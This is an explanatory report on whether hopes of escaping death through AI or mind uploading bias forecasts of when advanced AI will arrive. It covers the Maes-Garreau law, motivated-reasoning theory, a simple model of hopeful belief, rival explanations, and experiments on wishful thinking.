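# Whether hopes of personal transcendence distort forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

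## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Some people who forecast when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive also hope that it will save them from ageing and death. Critics have suspected that this hope biases the forecasts, so that people who badly want to live to see advanced AI come to expect it within their lifetimes. The suspicion goes back to a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

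Maes came to MIT around 1989 to work with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, according to the introduction to her interview *Intelligence Augmentation* (1998). She gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. Brooks attended, and about ten years later he described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reproduces. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted the "downloading of consciousness into silicon", and she plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy. By Brooks's account, the two matched for every person, and the technology would arrive "just in the nick of time".

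Brooks does not say in that passage how many people Maes found, who they were, or how close two dates had to be to count as a match. Maes neither published the talk nor kept the data. The festival's records do not supply these details either. Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) has no entry under the immortality title, and the text it lists under Maes's name, *Building Artificial Creatures*, is about animated animals that respond to a visitor's gestures.

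Joel Garreau, a reporter at *The Washington Post*, encountered the same hope while writing *Radical Evolution* (2005), a book about technologies that alter human bodies and minds. Garreau thought the hope was very old. In the prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, he lists Buddhist enlightenment, Christian sanctification and the New Soviet Man among earlier attempts to get past the limits of human nature. In a later chapter, *Prevail*, he reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier scorned "the religion of the elite technologists", whose believers expect computers to become a successor species.

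Kevin Kelly credits Garreau with widening Maes's observation by suggesting that people who begin to imagine almost any technology as achievable tend to expect it within their own lifetime. Kelly turned the two hunches into a "law" in 2007, in *The Maes-Garreau Point* on his technology blog, The Technium. He defines the "point" as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and sets it at one year short of that person's life expectancy. Kelly states the law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

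Kelly's law is considerably weaker than what Maes reported. For a thirty-year-old who can expect to live to eighty, Kelly's point is forty-nine years away, so a forecast of five years and a forecast of forty-five both satisfy the law, whereas the dates in Maes's plot clustered near the end of life. The cutoff also varies. For someone born in 1950, Maes's age of seventy gives 2020, and Kelly's formula with a lifespan of eighty gives 2029. Yet Kelly puts the point at 2040 for the baby boomers, whom he describes as born about 1950 and living about eighty years. For a chart of predictions, he assumed that everyone lives to a hundred, which would make it about 2050. These cutoffs span thirty years, so many forecasts fit or miss depending on which one is used.

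Kelly says that he shares the hope of living forever. He also offers an explanation that has little to do with hope, which is that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death and so predict that events will happen within the period they can picture.

### The terms

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. It can be a single date or a spread of probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2050. The forecast horizon is the number of years between the day of the forecast and the date it names. Interest in timelines now extends beyond a few futurists. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* survey collected timelines from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records.

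The "stated level" of AI varies between forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work, but definitions differ. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who has popularised the subject, defines it as AI that "exceeds human intelligence". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, calls that definition vague and considers another, a machine that can do everything a typical adult can do. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarked that people have argued for years over whether AGI is already here. Surveys of researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The cost condition makes HLMI harder to achieve than most versions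 of AGI. Two people who give different dates may therefore be predicting different machines.

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast for people to foresee or follow. The usual argument for it comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at all such tasks could therefore design a still better machine, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the term its present meaning. In *The Singularity* (1993), he expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the human era to end shortly afterwards, a forecast that offers little promise of rescue. The same person can also expect AGI and the singularity at very different times.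 Kurzweil expects AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

Mind uploading, which Maes's colleagues called downloading, means copying a person's mind into a computer in the hope that the person survives there. The roboticist Hans Moravec described two ways of doing it in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, a text on the Leadership University website. In one, the mind is transferred step by step until the old body is disconnected and the computer is put into a new one. In the other, a single high-resolution scan of the brain produces a new "you" all at once. Moravec answered the objection that the scan makes only a copy, while the original stays behind, by saying that a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* is more doubtful, asking "Who would I be?" For this report, whether the copy would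 be the same person matters less than whether the forecaster believes it would, because that belief could give them a personal stake in when advanced AI arrives.

A second way to avoid death would be through medicine. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for each year that passes. Suppose a woman of eighty can expect to live nine more years. When she turns eighty-one, she can expect somewhat fewer than nine more if medicine is below escape velocity, but still at least nine if it has reached it. Kurzweil said in 2024 that diligent people would reach this point by 2029.

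On either route, someone who dies a year before the technology works gets nothing from it, while someone who lives a year longer may gain centuries of life. As Kelly tells it, this is why Maes's colleagues cared about AI: they expected the first superhuman AI to develop uploading almost at once, so they needed only to stay alive until then. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* distinguishes uploading and the singularity, which might fairly directly save a person from death, from human-level AI, which by itself does not appear to. If a wish to survive distorts forecasts, the effect should be strongest in dates for uploading, and should appear in dates for AGI mainly among people who think AGI would quickly lead to uploading.

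Personal transcendence means an escape from ordinary human limits, above all death, that a person hopes to experience in their own lifetime. For example, Minsky's essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* imagines people freed from biology and able to choose how long they live, "with the option of immortality". *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes the futurist Max More as saying in 1994, "I enjoy being human but I am not content." The term excludes the hope that AI will cure diseases for one's grandchildren, or that humanity will one day spread through the galaxy. Those hopes may also bias a forecast, but they give nobody a reason to care whether advanced AI arrives before or after their own death.

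### Three claims in one

People who say that hope distorts AI timelines may mean that it makes predicted dates earlier, that it places them just inside the predictor's lifetime, or that it makes people slow to give up a date that fails. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

If hope makes forecasts earlier, then of two people with the same evidence, one who longs for personal transcendence through AI should name an earlier date than one who doesn't. This effect need not depend on age, since hope might make a student's forecast and a pensioner's both ten years earlier.

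Maes's observation is more specific because it ties the predicted date to the forecaster's age. Suppose three people make forecasts in 2000, aged thirty, fifty and seventy, and all expect to live to eighty. If each predicts that advanced AI will arrive just before their own death, they will name dates shortly before 2050, 2030 and 2010. A forecaster of age *a* who expects to live to age *L* should therefore have a horizon a little under *L* − *a*, which shrinks by one year for every year of age. This pattern can conflict with the claim that such hopes make forecasts too early. If the evidence available in 2000 pointed to 2030, the thirty-year-old's date would be almost twenty years too late.

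Slowness to give up a date concerns what a forecaster does after making the forecast. A forecaster might reach a date by sober reasoning and then refuse to give it up after building a life around it, while another might pick a date out of longing and drop it readily when it fails. A revision would be a symptom of this slowness if it were smaller or later than the evidence called for, or if the new date kept the hoped-for transcendence as close as the old one did. Revising a date is not a symptom in itself, since anyone who learns something new about a hard problem ought to revise.

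All three claims are causal, so a correlation between hope and early forecasts is not enough to establish them. The forecast may have produced the hope, because a person who becomes convinced on good evidence that AGI is near may start to hope for things that seemed pointless to hope for before.

### Motive and truth

None of this bears directly on when AGI will arrive. Why a person believes something is a separate question from whether it is true, and philosophers call confusing the two the genetic fallacy. A forecast that puts AGI within the forecaster's lifetime is not a sign of error either, because if AGI arrives in a given year, every correct forecast by someone alive that year will have put it within that person's lifetime.

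Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, makes both kinds of argument in his 2012 *Scientific American* column, "In the Year 9595". He distrusts any prophet who schedules the biggest event in history for the prophet's own lifetime. Separately, he argues that AI is centuries away from matching human intelligence, because scientists had the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system and still could not explain how the worm "thinks". Kurzweil's wish to live forever has no bearing on whether the worm argument is sound. Shermer's distrust alone would not have led him to an estimate of "centuries", or to any other date.

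A forecaster's motive matters when readers have to rely on the forecaster's judgement. If an argument is set out in full, a reader can check the steps and ignore the person who made it. This is seldom possible with long-range timelines, because they depend heavily on judgements about which trends will last and which obstacles are serious, and readers have to take much of this on trust. *Futurist predictions*, an essay on Dan Luu's website, points out that very few people who make forecasts so far ahead have a track record that could justify such trust. Technical skill is an imperfect substitute. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, notes that a researcher can publish papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being well calibrated about the field as a whole.

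A reader in this position needs to know what besides the evidence affects a forecast. A forecaster's wish to survive has no bearing on when engineers will succeed. As AI Impacts argues, the more wishful thinking (judging an outcome likelier, or nearer, because one wants it) determines a forecast, the less accurate one should expect the forecast to be. How much to discount such a forecast depends on the size of the effect. If hope were known to bring forecast dates forward by five years, a reader could add five years back and lose little accuracy. If the size is unknown, the reader should use a wider range of dates. Agreement among forecasters who share the hope is also weaker evidence, because their judgments are not fully independent.

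### What the evidence could show

Psychological theory can supply a mechanism and the conditions under which it should operate, but the effect may be weak in practice. In experiments, researchers can assign the desire at random and see whether belief follows, which they can't do with archived forecasts. However, a wish to win a small, immediate prize is not much like a wish to escape death. Members of religious movements that set dates for the end of the world had more comparable stakes, and these movements show how people behave when the date passes. But the movements that lasted left fuller records than those that dissolved, and a resemblance between believers and forecasters is not evidence that the forecasters' dates are wrong.

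Forecasters' own statements can establish who hopes for personal transcendence, but they rarely show what date the same person would have predicted without that hope. Comparing predicted dates with the predictors' years of birth tests almost directly whether people expect AI within their own lifetimes, but it would miss a hope that made everyone's date earlier by the same amount. Detecting that effect requires comparing people who have the hope with people who lack it, which surveys can do. AI Impacts proposes a check of this sort, on whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Even a clear difference would not establish the cause, because people who think AI is near may be more likely to choose to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* adds that such differences between groups are hard to separate from differences in expertise.

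Forecasts whose deadlines have passed can show whether the predicted dates were too early. Early dates alone would not show that hope distorted the forecasts, because people underestimate how long all sorts of projects will take, including many they do not much look forward to. Revisions can help test the claim that forecasters are slow to change their dates, provided there is an independent estimate of how much they should have changed them.

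## How a hope could change a forecast

If hope changes a person's forecast, it has to do so through reasoning that seems sound to them, because wanting something to be true is rarely enough to make a person believe it. Someone who longs to live for centuries cannot simply decide that AGI will arrive by 2040.

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how this could happen. She proposed that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and accept it only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wish influences which memories, facts and rules of inference they use. They don't notice that they are using only part of what they know, or that a different wish might have led them to argue the opposite.

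### Finding reasons

A wish can affect what people remember. In an experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group was quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled more of them. But extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did. In Kunda's words, people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits."

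The wish also affects how critically people judge evidence. Kunda and a colleague had people read about a study of caffeine and a serious disease. Readers whose caffeine habits made the result unwelcome found fewer strengths in the study's methods. They could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones, but they rated all of them lower.

A person who hopes that AI will arrive in time to save them might recall machines that did better than expected more easily than projects that stalled. They might accept an essay that predicts AGI by 2045 after one reading, but search an essay that predicts 2150 for doubtful assumptions. Their doubts could all be reasonable, but raising them about only one of the essays would still be biased.

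Kunda suggests that a wish may only determine which question people ask themselves. People tend to look for evidence that fits whatever idea they are testing, so someone who asks "Could AGI arrive before I die?" will collect reasons why it could. In the studies Kunda reviews, telling people to be objective did not correct this tendency, but asking them how they would have judged a study with the opposite results did.

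Hope can influence a forecast more when the terms are vague. Most people rate themselves above average in sensitivity, for example, partly because they can each choose a definition that suits them, and the tendency weakens when researchers supply the definition. If forecasters also choose definitions that suit them, hope should affect dates for "AGI" or "the singularity" more than dates for a machine that passes a specified test. Expertise may not offer much protection, since an expert can find more arguments on either side. In Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan points to research in which scientists, too, sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked the conclusion it supported.

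### The benefit and cost of a hopeful belief

Kunda's account explains how a wish could alter a forecast, but gives no way to work out by how much. Economists have tried to do that by treating a belief as something with benefits and drawbacks. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who expects to be rich next year is happier this year, whether or not the money comes, but may save too little by acting on that belief. Brunnermeier and Parker ask which beliefs would make a person happiest on average over a lifetime, counting both effects.

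In most cases, the belief that best balances the pleasure of optimism against the harm it does is somewhat too optimistic. Suppose an investor has put exactly the right amount of money into a risky share. If optimism leads them to put in slightly more, it does almost no harm, just as one step from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height. But the pleasure of expecting a higher return grows in proportion to the optimism. A little optimism therefore brings more pleasure than harm, and the harm only catches up as the belief gets further from the truth.

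Brunnermeier and Parker treat this calculation as hard-wired rather than conscious, so people do not know their beliefs are biased. They also assume that nobody can believe in something impossible. People may be far too confident of winning a lottery, for example, but only if they have a ticket. On this assumption, hoping that AI will defeat death will not change the minds of people who are certain it never will.

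The model also shows how a biased belief can survive repeated disappointment. In one example, a saver overestimates future income and so earns less than expected, on average, year after year. The saver takes each year's income into account but attributes the bad years to chance and never learns that the original belief was wrong. A forecaster could likewise attribute missed AI milestones to chance and keep the original bias.

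Kunda describes a similar pattern among fans of a losing sports team. They kept their faith in the team when researchers reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game, and lost some of it when there was no such fluke. Kunda adds that the two sets of fans may have rated the teams differently to begin with. If forecasters resemble these fans, they should keep faith longest in failed forecasts that have a ready excuse, such as a cut in research funding.

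### A worked example

A much simpler model than Brunnermeier and Parker's is enough to show what determines the size of the effect. Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that life-saving AI will arrive within a forecaster's lifetime, while the forecaster believes the probability is *q*. Let *a* (no longer an age) measure how much pleasure the forecaster gets from the hope, and *c* how costly it is to be wrong. The forecaster settles on the belief *q* that maximises

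*a·q − c·(q − p)²*

The first term is the pleasure, which rises steadily with belief. The second is the cost, which rises with the square of the error, so small errors are very cheap and large ones expensive. The best *q* is the point at which a little more belief would add as much cost as pleasure. At that point *a* = 2*c*(*q* − *p*), and so

*q = p + a/(2c)*

With *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.25, belief rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The first percentage point of extra belief adds 0.001 of pleasure and 0.000025 of loss, so the pleasure is forty times the loss. The net gain shrinks with each further point and reaches zero at a belief of 0.5. If being wrong is four times as harmful, so that *c* = 1, belief rises only to 0.35.

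If a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving within their expected lifetime, their median arrival date is the end of that lifetime. At 30%, the median falls after their expected death. Raising the estimate from 30% to 50% could therefore turn "probably too late for me" into an even chance of living to see it.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of the same form for people who may be about to receive an electric shock. In the model, a person who is wrong loses money for giving an inaccurate answer and also bears the mental burden of believing something against the evidence. Engelmann and colleagues assume that this burden is greater when the evidence is clearer.

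Both parts are often small for AI timelines. Someone who writes that AI will arrive by 2045 usually has no money riding on it and can't be proved wrong for many years. The evidence is also open to several readings, which makes a hopeful one easier to defend. Under the model, hope should therefore distort forecasts most when they are distant and the forecaster has staked nothing on them. It should have less effect on someone who has bet money on a date or must decide whether to keep saving for old age.

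How far off the predicted event is matters here mainly because it delays the penalty for being wrong. In Brunnermeier and Parker's saving example, people with many years ahead of them are more realistic, because overspending a little every year would add up to a large loss. A wrong forecast about a distant event can likewise do serious harm if someone acts on it every year.

Higher stakes may not always reduce the bias. In the formula, the bias depends on the ratio of *a* to *c*, so if a person's hope and their loss from being wrong both grow tenfold, the bias stays the same. Kunda suspected that high stakes could even increase the bias, because people with more to lose from being wrong might work harder to justify what they want to believe. In three of their first four experiments, Engelmann and colleagues found that paying people more for accuracy did not reduce their wishful thinking.

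The formula is also wrong at the extremes, because it adds the same twenty points to any starting belief and would raise a 1% chance to 21%. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) avoids this by penalizing a belief more heavily the more plainly the evidence contradicts it. In the simplest case, with two outcomes, hope multiplies the odds of the good outcome by a fixed amount (worked out in an earlier version, Caplin and Leahy, 2016). A hope strong enough to raise 30% to 50% would then raise 1% only to a little over 2%, and 95% to just under 98%. Hope can therefore change a forecast most when the evidence leaves the matter open. It has little effect on people who think AI will almost certainly come too late for them or who are already nearly sure that it will come in time.

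Maes reported that predicted dates bunch just before the forecaster's death. The models so far don't explain this, because in them hope makes arrival within a lifetime more likely without favouring the last few years of it. Explaining the bunching requires also assuming that moving a date by many years is harder than moving it by a few.

Suppose three people read the evidence as pointing to 2060, and each wants to live to see advanced AI badly enough to move that date by up to fifteen years. The first expects to live until 2070, so leaves the date at 2060. The second expects to die in 2050 and moves the date to 2049. The third expects to die in 2030 and would have to move the date by more than thirty years, so also stays at 2060. Only the second person's date falls just before their expected death, like the dates on Maes's plot. If hope works like this, the pattern should appear among people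 whose unbiased date would fall a little after their expected death, and it could easily be missed in a sample of all ages.

### Fear

Many people who expect advanced AI dread it. Dread makes *a* negative in the formula, because believing that AI is near is unpleasant. With *a* = −0.1 and the other numbers as before, belief falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the forecaster's dates move later. Engelmann and colleagues' model gives the same result for people who fear a shock, who find comfort in thinking it less likely.

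But fear could also make people forecast earlier dates. Overlooking a real threat usually does more harm than preparing for a false one, so someone who is unsure whether the chance of dangerous AI within twenty years is 20% or 40% may think it safer to assume 40%. Kunda's point about questions also applies here, since a frightened person is likely to ask whether the danger could come soon and will then find reasons why it could. People may also expect the worst to make it less painful when it comes, which Engelmann and colleagues call "defensive pessimism". Caplin and Leahy accept that a fear of disappointment, or a wish to guard against mistakes in one's own model of the world, might make people too pessimistic.

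The theory therefore does not settle whether fear makes forecasts earlier or later, and finding out will require surveys of fearful forecasters. Many forecasters feel both hope and fear, because they think AI might either cure ageing or kill everyone. If the two feelings were equally strong, *a* would be close to zero and the forecast would hardly change, however much the person cared about the outcome.

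### Rival explanations

Forecasts of early arrival could have causes other than a hope of personal transcendence. Psychologists have trouble separating such causes even in the laboratory. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists how to tell whether a biased judgement comes from motivated reasoning among the field's open questions. However, the competing explanations predict different patterns.

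People may expect whatever would make them richer. In a survey of Japanese firms cited by Caplin and Leahy, exporters, who gain from a weak yen, tended to expect a larger fall in the yen, and importers tended to expect a larger rise. *Twisting the truth* (Kovach 2020) models people who give too much weight to outcomes in which something they already own pays off. If money explains early forecasts of advanced AI, people who hold shares in AI companies or need to raise funds should give earlier dates, whatever they feel about death. A retired engineer who has no investments but strongly wishes to live forever should show no bias.

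Money can also lead people to give forecasts they do not believe. A founder might promise investors AGI in five years while privately expecting it in fifteen, so the founder's anonymous forecast would be later than the public one. A date that comes from hope should be the same in both, because the hopeful person sincerely believes it. Publicity can produce a similar gap without anyone lying or changing their mind, because a journalist looking for a striking quotation will prefer a forecaster who says five years to one who says fifty.

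**Selection into the field.** People who already think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. Kunda discusses the same difficulty in interpreting a study that found smokers less persuaded than non-smokers by an official report on the dangers of smoking. The smokers may have been protecting a habit they enjoyed, or they may have thought smoking fairly safe before they saw the report.

If selection explains why people in AI forecast early dates, newcomers should already expect early dates when they join the field, and their forecasts should not move earlier as they grow older and have more need of rescue. Comparing AI researchers with the public would not show whether this is so. Kunda made a better comparison in another caffeine study, which gave readers an article saying that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted the article more than women who consumed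 little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but no personal reason to worry, showed no such difference. A similar study of AI forecasts would compare researchers with the same training and prior views, only some of whom hope that AI will save their lives.

A forecaster with no firm view may copy a date from colleagues. Dates should then be similar within a laboratory or a circle of friends, regardless of members' ages, and should move together after a respected member changes theirs. Copying can also hide the influence of hope. If one admired person picks 2045 because they long to see advanced AI, and fifty others copy them, the fifty will share the distorted date but not the longing, and a survey would find no link between people's hopes and their forecasts.

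Forecasters may also defend a date because it has become part of who they are. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss coffee drinkers who reject bad news about coffee. These people may want to keep enjoying it, or they may see themselves as coffee drinkers and take the news personally. Someone who has argued for an early singularity for twenty years may similarly take evidence against it personally. If so, the longer they have publicly defended the date, the more they should resist changing it, even if they have no wish to live forever.

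Forecasters may name early dates because the evidence supports them. If so, their dates should move later after bad news as readily as they move earlier after good news, and people who know the same things should give similar dates whatever they hope for. Following one person's forecasts over a lifetime is a weak test, because the time left until a fixed date such as 2045 shrinks every year, whether the person chose that date for good reasons or because they expect to die soon after it. A better test is to compare forecasts made at the same time by people of different ages, since thirty-year-olds and seventy-year-olds who read the same evidence soundly should give about the same date.

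## Experiments on desire and belief

In the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) cites these figures as an early sign that people expect what they want. But some voters come to favour whoever looks likely to win, and learning something about a candidate may lead a voter both to like the candidate and to expect them to win. Experimenters therefore have to create the desire themselves to isolate its effect on expectations.

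Surprisingly few researchers have done this, and their results are less clear than the familiarity of the phrase "wishful thinking" would suggest.

### An elusive effect

The best-known doubts about wishful thinking come from *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995). In its first four experiments, people looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours at random. Those who stood to gain if that colour came up gave no higher estimates than those who stood to lose.

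Two further experiments used short stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Details that made one rival more appealing did not make readers think that rival was more likely to win. Promising readers a ticket for a $75 lottery if a particular rival won did have a slight effect. In the last experiment, people judged whether the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who would win a prize if it did judged the move no more likely than those who would win if it didn't. But the experiment also offered $20 to the most accurate participant, which Krizan and Windschitl note may have suppressed any bias.

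Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that a wish can affect which evidence comes to mind but not how people judge a given body of evidence. This agrees with much of Kunda's account, and it would explain why the experiments with beads failed to find an effect, since all the evidence was in the jar. Someone forecasting AGI, by contrast, has to decide what counts as evidence.

The same two researchers and a colleague later studied football predictions, where they expected biases to be rampant. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. Their companion paper is titled *Wishful thinking in predicting world cup results: Still elusive*. One difficulty with any such design is that the prize also draws attention to the team, and people may rate a team more highly just because they have been thinking about it.

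Krizan and Windschitl looked for every experiment that varied what people wanted and gave them no control over the outcome. They found 17 reports, mostly on games of chance. In a typical game, from 1951, children said whether they expected to draw a picture card from a pack. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The difference was smaller among adults. In a 1953 version with students, 61% expected to draw the marked card when it would win them points, and 48% when it would lose them points.

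The pooled results depend heavily on what the experimenters asked for:

| Task | Answer requested | Samples | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A prediction of what would happen | 12 (841 people) | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Games of chance | A probability or confidence rating | 9 (286 people) | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Contests and other realistic events | A probability | 5 (409 people) | 0.20 standard deviations |

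If an outcome has an even chance, odds 2.26 times as high would mean that about 60% of people predict it when they want it and about 40% when they don't. But wanting an outcome had essentially no effect on the probabilities people stated in the same sort of game. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people who know that half the cards are marked can simply answer "50%" when asked for a probability. When asked which card will come up, they suggest, people have no basis for choosing, so their wish can decide the answer.

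This suggests that hope might influence forecasters more when they name a single year than when they spread probabilities over many years. But the card players could rely on known proportions. Nobody knows the proportion of possible futures in which AGI arrives by 2045, so asking for probabilities may do much less to reduce the influence of hope on AI forecasts.

The pooled effect for realistic events is small and comes from very uneven results. In two experiments with darts, people assigned to arbitrary teams rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In Krizan and Windschitl's trivia contest, people were too optimistic about a teammate in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. They seem to have forgotten that the opponent would face the same questions. A wish to win would have made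 them optimistic in both kinds of category.

Krizan and Windschitl think predictions may be harder to bias than judgements such as ratings of one's own character, because people know that predictions will be tested against events. A forecast of AGI by 2045 can be tested this way, but a forecaster who is now seventy may not live to see the result.

### Farmers, bakers and football fans

Price charts leave more room for interpretation than cards do. Mayraz (2011), in a paper also called *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts adapted from real share prices but presented as wheat prices. Each chart stopped before day 100, and the students had to predict that day's price, which would be between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned more if the price was high, and "bakers" earned more if it was low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Mayraz assigned the roles at random,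 and both groups saw the same charts.

Farmers predicted prices that were £452 higher on average, with a standard error of £123. The gap is statistically significant but less than 4% of the price range, and the students' roles explained only about 2% of the variation in their predictions for a given chart. The gap was £635 for the charts that left students most uncertain and £269 for the rest. These figures exclude 13 students who admitted to shading their answers, and including them reduces the overall gap to £390.

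Mayraz also tested Brunnermeier and Parker's model, which assumes that people balance the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the losses it causes. By Mayraz's calculation, the model implied that raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 should cut the gap to a fifth of its size. Instead, the gap was £298 with the small bonus and £645 with the large one. The increase may well be due to chance, but the data rule out the predicted fall.

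Mayraz's result has not replicated. Engelmann and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found the opposite, with people leaning towards the outcome that would pay them less. The economist Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. Mayraz's experiment is therefore better evidence of how small such an effect might be than of whether it reliably exists.

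Sports fans care who wins even when no experimenter pays them to. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) asked 770 fans of American football to predict the winner of one game. About half got a game involving their favourite team, and the others got a game between two teams they felt fairly neutral about. A correct prediction earned some fans a $5 gift certificate and others a $50 one. Las Vegas oddsmakers provided an independent estimate of which team was stronger.

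Even with $50 at stake, the odds that a person picked the stronger team were about four times as high among its fans as among neutral people, and about a quarter as high among its opponent's fans. Among fans, 81% picked their favourite team for $5 and 76% did for $50, a difference that could easily be chance. The bias was somewhat weaker but still strong among the 313 people who said they were extremely motivated to be accurate and whose other answers also suggested that they believed their prediction. Simmons and Massey accept that $500 or $50,000 might have had more effect, and they think a few fans did pick their team without believing it would win.

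The experimenters could choose which game a fan predicted, but they couldn't change the fan's favourite team. Fans probably know more about their own team, and what they know may be flattering, which could explain some of their optimism. Love, Kopeć and Guest (2015), in *Optimism bias in fans and sports reporters*, found that reporters assigned to a team by the broadcaster ESPN were also too optimistic about it. The reporters may have grown fond of their teams, or months of watching one team may have made its strengths easy to recall. The study also found that fans were too pessimistic about teams they disliked, which attention alone doesn't easily explain.

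Experience does not always remove the bias. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions from 386 NFL fans every week of the 2008 season and offered them up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, according to Pacific Standard's *Hope Springs Eternal for NFL Fans*. The fans became better forecasters over the season. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Irrational Optimism* reports that they were as biased towards their own team after four months as after four weeks. People who forecast AGI get much less feedback than these fans did.

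### Fear of a loss

Most laboratory studies of wishful thinking have offered people something to gain. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that fear of a loss might be a stronger motive and tested this in five experiments with 1,714 people in all.

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam wore an electrode on one wrist. A striped patch flashed on a screen for about a seventh of a second, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. In each trial, one of the two tilts meant a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock within eight seconds. Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could earn them up to €20, so they had good reason to report what they saw. They were still worse at identifying the tilt when it was the one linked to a shock.

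The same thing happened in three online experiments with 1,054 people, where the threat was losing money. The bias was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Raising the possible loss made people more anxious but did not detectably increase the bias.

In the fifth experiment, some people read about the money as a possible loss and others as a possible gain. People showed wishful thinking when it was described as a loss but leaned towards pessimism when it was described as a gain. This may be why experiments that offer prizes have produced mixed results.

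A person who hopes that AI will defeat death can think of this as gaining centuries of life or as avoiding the loss of the life they have. This evidence suggests that thinking about the loss should bias them more, but the bias need not make their AI timeline earlier. The participants in Amsterdam comforted themselves by perceiving less of a threat, and a person afraid of dying could do the same by expecting to live to ninety-five. They could also find comfort in religion. In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2022, Engelmann and colleagues mention suggestive evidence that people who showed more wishful thinking were also more likely to believe in an afterlife.

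Higher pay for accuracy did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments, but it did in the fourth. In that experiment, people saw 100 red and blue dots and had up to 40 seconds to decide which colour was more common, so they could count them. The higher payment helped those who worked harder and became more accurate as a result. Money seems to have reduced wishful thinking by getting people to collect better evidence, and there was no sign that it made them more honest with themselves about the evidence they had. A forecaster with money on AGI might read more papers, but has no evidence that would settle the question as directly as counting the dots.

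Bias also varied between participants but was fairly stable within each person, and some consistently leaned towards pessimism. A small average effect could therefore hide a large effect in a minority of people, which matters if those who most want AI to save them are also the most eager to publish forecasts.

### Good news, bad news and dates

A forecaster who starts out biased could still correct the forecast as news comes in. In 2011, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues argued that people do this unevenly. They asked participants to estimate their own risk of various misfortunes, told them the average risk, and asked again. Participants changed their estimates more when the news was good than when it was bad.

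In 2016, Shah and colleagues objected that rational people could produce the same pattern. For example, a woman might think that the average risk of some illness is 40% and that her own healthy habits halve it to 20%. She then learns that the average is only 30%. This is good news, and she sensibly lowers her estimate of her own risk to 15%. A researcher who compares the 30% with her original 20% will record it as bad news that she ignored. Engelmann and colleagues add that these studies never varied what people wanted. The studies therefore only weakly support the idea that hopeful AI forecasters discount bad news.

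Hardly any of the experiments so far asked people *when* something would happen. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald did in a 1997 study of taxpayers, and found that people who expected a refund predicted earlier filing dates for themselves than people who didn't. Critics say AI forecasts show the same association between wanting something and predicting an earlier date.

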